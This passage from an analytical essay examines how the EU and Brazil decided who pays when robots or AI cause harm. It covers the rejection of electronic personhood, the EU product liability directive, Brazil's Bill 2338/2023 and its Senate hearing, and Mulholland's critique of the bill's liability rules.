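Negri worried that Brazil might import electronic personhood from the European Union. It has not, partly because the EU abandoned the idea. Legislators in both places still had to decide who pays when a robot hurts somebody, and they looked to people and companies instead of creating a new kind of legal person.

### How Europe dropped the electronic person

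In April 2018, more than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics sent the European Commission an open letter opposing electronic personhood. Nevejans led the effort, and parts of the letter repeat her 2016 study. The signatories rejected the claim that liability for damage done by a learning robot was impossible to prove, and they thought Parliament had overestimated the abilities of even the most advanced robots.

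They then considered three legal models. If a robot's status followed that of a human being, the robot could claim a right to dignity, pay or citizenship. The company model requires humans to represent and direct the legal entity. A trust, in which one person manages assets for another's benefit, needs a human trustee and would not settle who is liable. Their point about proof matters more than these comparisons, because electronic personhood loses its main purpose if victims can already identify someone who must pay.

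In November 2019, an expert group advising the Commission on liability saw no need for electronic persons, because the law could attribute the harm to existing persons. The group argued that an electronic person would need its own funds, which would in effect cap what victims could recover. Victims would then try to recover from whoever was behind it, as they do with companies. Nunes de Souza made much the same prediction about Brazilian courts a year later. The group limited its conclusion to liability and took no position on company law, such as whether an AI could sit on a board.

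Parliament changed course on 20 October 2020 in a resolution on civil liability for AI, which passed by 626 votes to 25. Members stated that AI systems did not need legal personality, because somebody had nearly always built, deployed or interfered with the system that caused the harm. They accepted that tracing a particular harmful act to a human decision might be impossible in practice, and proposed making the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable anyway.

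A draft regulation attached to the resolution would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. Operators of other systems would have been liable for fault, but would have had to prove that they had taken proper care. Of all the European texts, the draft comes closest to what Doneda and colleagues had preferred in 2018, since it made clear who had to pay, required insurance and created no new legal person. But it was again only a request, and the Commission did not propose it.

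In September 2022 the European Commission instead proposed two directives. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw this proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. National law therefore still governs fault claims.

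The other proposal became Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 product liability directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs inside a robot or on a remote server, with an exception for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that makes an AI system is strictly liable for defects in it, like any other manufacturer.

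The customer whom Nevejans's self-learning robot injured in the fifth shop would have a better case under these rules. A court deciding whether the robot was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's recitals, which explain the articles, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. If the defect comes from software that the manufacturer still controls, the manufacturer also cannot rely on the robot's good condition when it left the factory.

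Customers' claims also become easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. The court then presumes that point, and the manufacturer can try to rebut it.

Some of the liability gap remains. In most countries, a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive does not cover the hire firm or the fifth shop, which are only operators and users, so claims against them depend on national law. It also does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, though member states may set up schemes to compensate victims when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

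### A Brazilian request to register AI as a legal entity

In 2022, while Europe was moving away from legal personhood for AI, a Brazilian Senate commission of jurists was preparing a bill on AI and accepting opinions from the public. Rafael De Conti (2022) proposed in his submission, *Parecer sobre a Normatização de Inteligência Artificial (IA) no Brasil*, that the law treat every AI as a legal entity. He sent it from a law firm's e-mail address. The opinion expressed his own view and had no official standing.

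He reasons, as the *Pensar* paper does in its question about foundations, that companies and the state are human creations with rights and duties, so an AI could have them too. He also works out the details, which that paper does not. The AI's founders would register it with the commercial registry, declare its purposes and the origin of its data, and pay in capital reserved for compensation. Victims would collect from this capital first and, if it ran out, from the company that created the AI. That company could recover the money from the algorithm's designers if they had acted negligently or intentionally.

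De Conti thus specifies where the money would come from, which the European Parliament did not do in 2017. The pedestrian injured by the delivery robot could claim any shortfall from the company. But the law could simply make the company liable without any registration, so the new legal entity mainly adds a step to her claim.

De Conti's formula for the capital is also odd because it ties the amount to the founders' assets and the quantity of data the AI processes, whereas an insurer would set its premium by the expected damage. A delivery robot may process far less data than a chatbot that recommends films, yet it is much more likely to break somebody's leg.

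Besides compensation, he wanted 20% of what each AI produces, after tax, to go to a public basic income fund, with the share rising to 50% after fourteen years. Legal-entity status would then serve a purpose it never had in the European proposal, but Congress could levy the same charge on the companies that own the AI.

### Souza at the Senate hearing

The jurists did not adopt De Conti's idea. Their draft, which Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in May 2023 as Bill 2338/2023, required the supplier or operator of an AI system to compensate victims in full, however autonomous the system was.

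On 26 October 2023, a Senate committee held a hearing on the bill, and the liability regime was one of the announced topics. The transcript, Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), lists Souza as a consultant to the Brazilian Internet Association (Abranet), and he told the senators he was representing it. Abranet had more than 400 members, including internet providers, payment companies and digital platforms. His remarks are therefore evidence of an industry association's position as well as his own views.

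Souza's main criticism was that the bill's two categories of company, supplier and operator, were not enough for the many businesses that develop, train, customise, sell and maintain AI. He asked where the developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Llama, on which others build applications) would fit. He also argued that AI is not a sector, because soon every company would use it, and he disliked the bill's phrase "person affected by artificial intelligence systems" because it made an everyday experience sound exceptional. He did not discuss robot personhood or choose between strict and fault liability.

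He did not connect this criticism to compensation, but it affects who pays. Suppose a robot maker adapts another company's foundation model and sells the robot to the delivery company. If the model's developer counts as a supplier, it might have to compensate a pedestrian injured by a robot it has never seen. If it doesn't, the other two companies bear the whole cost, even when the fault lies in the model. In 2018 Souza and his co-authors had asked which of three companies should pay when a robot causes damage, and by 2023 the supply chain included more companies.

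Adriana Rollo, who spoke for the International Association of Artificial Intelligence, went further and criticized the bill's strict liability. She pointed out that consumers already had this protection under the Consumer Defence Code, and asked why similar rules should apply to two businesses that could negotiate their own contract. She also argued that nobody holds the knife maker Tramontina responsible for a stabbing.

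Her point about contracts between businesses is reasonable, but the comparison with knives works poorly for robots. A person who stabs someone decides to do it, but a delivery robot may swerve into a pedestrian without anyone having decided that it should. Even a knife maker can be liable if the blade snaps in normal use.

Another speaker, the lawyer Patrícia Peck, said that an AI, like a human, should not be able to plead ignorance of the law. She described such duties as factory obligations, and gave the example of a smart car that should not leave the plant without knowing the traffic code. Manufacturers can owe duties of this kind without the car being a legal person.

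### What the Senate changed

The Senate passed a different version on 10 December 2024. It replaced the supplier and operator with developers, distributors and deployers, which partly addresses the complaint about categories. Rollo had made that complaint at the same hearing before Souza spoke, so the change doesn't show that Souza influenced the bill.

The liability rules changed more. Caitlin Mulholland, who teaches law at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, compares the jurists' draft with the Senate's text in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (2026). She prefers the draft.

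| Question | Bill as introduced in 2023 | Bill as the Senate passed it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What if the system is high-risk? | Supplier or operator is strictly liable | The Civil Code or a special law decides, and the judge considers the system's risk and autonomy |
| What if it is not high-risk? | The law presumes fault, and the company must disprove it | The same rules as for a high-risk system |
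| What if the victim is a consumer? | Consumer Defence Code | Consumer Defence Code |
| When does the burden of proof shift? | Automatically, if the system is not high-risk | When the victim is at a disadvantage, or the system's workings make proof excessively burdensome |

The change might make little difference to the pedestrian if the robot was delivering a meal, because the Consumer Defence Code would probably cover her under either version. It matters more if the robot was carrying parts between two factories. She would have had a good argument for strict liability under the jurists' version, because its list of high-risk systems included autonomous vehicles that could endanger people. Under the Senate's text, she has to persuade a judge that robot deliveries are inherently risky, as she would without the bill. The judge must now consider the robot's autonomy and risk, which may help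 her, but the text does not specify how much weight to give either.

Article 37, on the burden of proof, is a clearer gain. Mulholland considers it an advance, but an incomplete one, because it does not define how difficult proof must be and may benefit victims who can afford technical experts more than others. She understates the reversal by describing it as a mere possibility. Under the article she quotes, the judge *will* reverse the burden once either condition is met, so judges would have discretion only over whether a condition is met.

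### Mulholland's case for special rules

Mulholland argues that the Senate's text mostly restates existing law, since the two codes would apply anyway. Her deeper objection concerns causation. A generative AI system samples its output from probabilities, so a victim may never be able to work out why it acted as it did. She would let courts presume causation when an activity creates a particular risk and the victim suffers the typical harm. The pedestrian would then have to show that delivery robots carry a risk of collisions and that a collision injured her, but would not have to explain the robot's software.

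She also discusses a São Paulo case from October 2024, in which a professional announcer claimed that a shopkeepers' association had used his voice in an advertisement made with Microsoft's Azure software. The trial judge dismissed the claim because an AI had generated the voice. The appeal court disagreed, holding that using a commercial AI tool does not release the user from its duty of care, and sent the case back for experts to compare the voices.

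Mulholland takes the case as confirmation that courts are filling a gap the legislature should have closed. The case supports her view that proof is difficult, because the announcer could hardly show that his voice was in the training data. But the appeal court easily identified a party that might owe compensation under existing law, and refused to let the association use the software to avoid responsibility. One ruling that ordered more evidence cannot establish how Brazilian courts will treat AI in general, but it gives some support to legislators who saw no need for a new legal person.

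The jurists' draft, which Mulholland prefers, could leave victims with less compensation. It made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable "na medida de sua participação" (to the extent of their participation) in the damage, which Mulholland welcomes as a way to handle long chains of companies. Suppose a court assigned 70% of the pedestrian's injury to the delivery company and 30% to a robot maker that has gone bankrupt. If the phrase divides the debt, the pedestrian collects only R$140,000 of her R$200,000. Under the ordinary rule that several wrongdoers are jointly liable, she could claim the full amount from the delivery company, which would then have to seek reimbursement from the robot maker.

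Mulholland is more persuasive on prevention. Under the draft, a company running a high-risk system would have known that it had to pay for any damage, which would have given it a reason to test the system and document its decisions. The Senate's text makes it harder to predict whether the company will have to pay. Mulholland suspects that the change served companies that wanted to avoid stricter liability, but she infers this from the rules themselves, and legislators may also have wanted to keep the codes consistent.

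She contrasts Brazil's choice with the EU's 2024 AI Act, which classifies systems by risk. That comparison fits safety obligations better than compensation. The AI Act does not determine who compensates an injured pedestrian, and the EU's new product liability rules apply to defective products regardless of risk category. Only the European Parliament's 2020 request linked strict liability to high risk, and it never became law.

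### A bill still in the Chamber

The Chamber of Deputies is still considering the Senate's text, which a special committee was examining by September 2025, according to Abinee's *Agenda do Congresso Nacional* (2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber was still drafting its version and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Such talks make sense because any changes would send the bill back to the Senate. Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). The liability rules could therefore change again.

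Legislators in Brazil and Europe have so far looked for ways to compensate victims without creating new legal persons, as the *Pensar* article prefers, but they have done much less about insurance, which it also favours. The EU did not adopt the compulsory insurance that Parliament requested in 2020, and the Brazilian liability articles that Mulholland quotes do not require any. Both approaches give victims a company to sue but do not ensure that it can pay. The partial agreement with the article does not show that Souza or his co-authors influenced the outcome, since Nevejans had recommended the same combination in 2016 and many others agreed with her.

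Congress is also considering a reform of the Civil Code, Bill 4/2025. Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária para examinar o Projeto de Lei n° 4, de 2025* (2026) records a temporary Senate committee's March 2026 hearing on the bill's civil liability rules. As introduced, the bill's chapter on AI does not make AI a person, and it requires the law to attribute liability for damage to a natural person or a legal entity. This would stop a company from blaming a machine that is legally a thing, but would not rule out De Conti's proposal, because the registered AI he proposes would itself be a legal entity.
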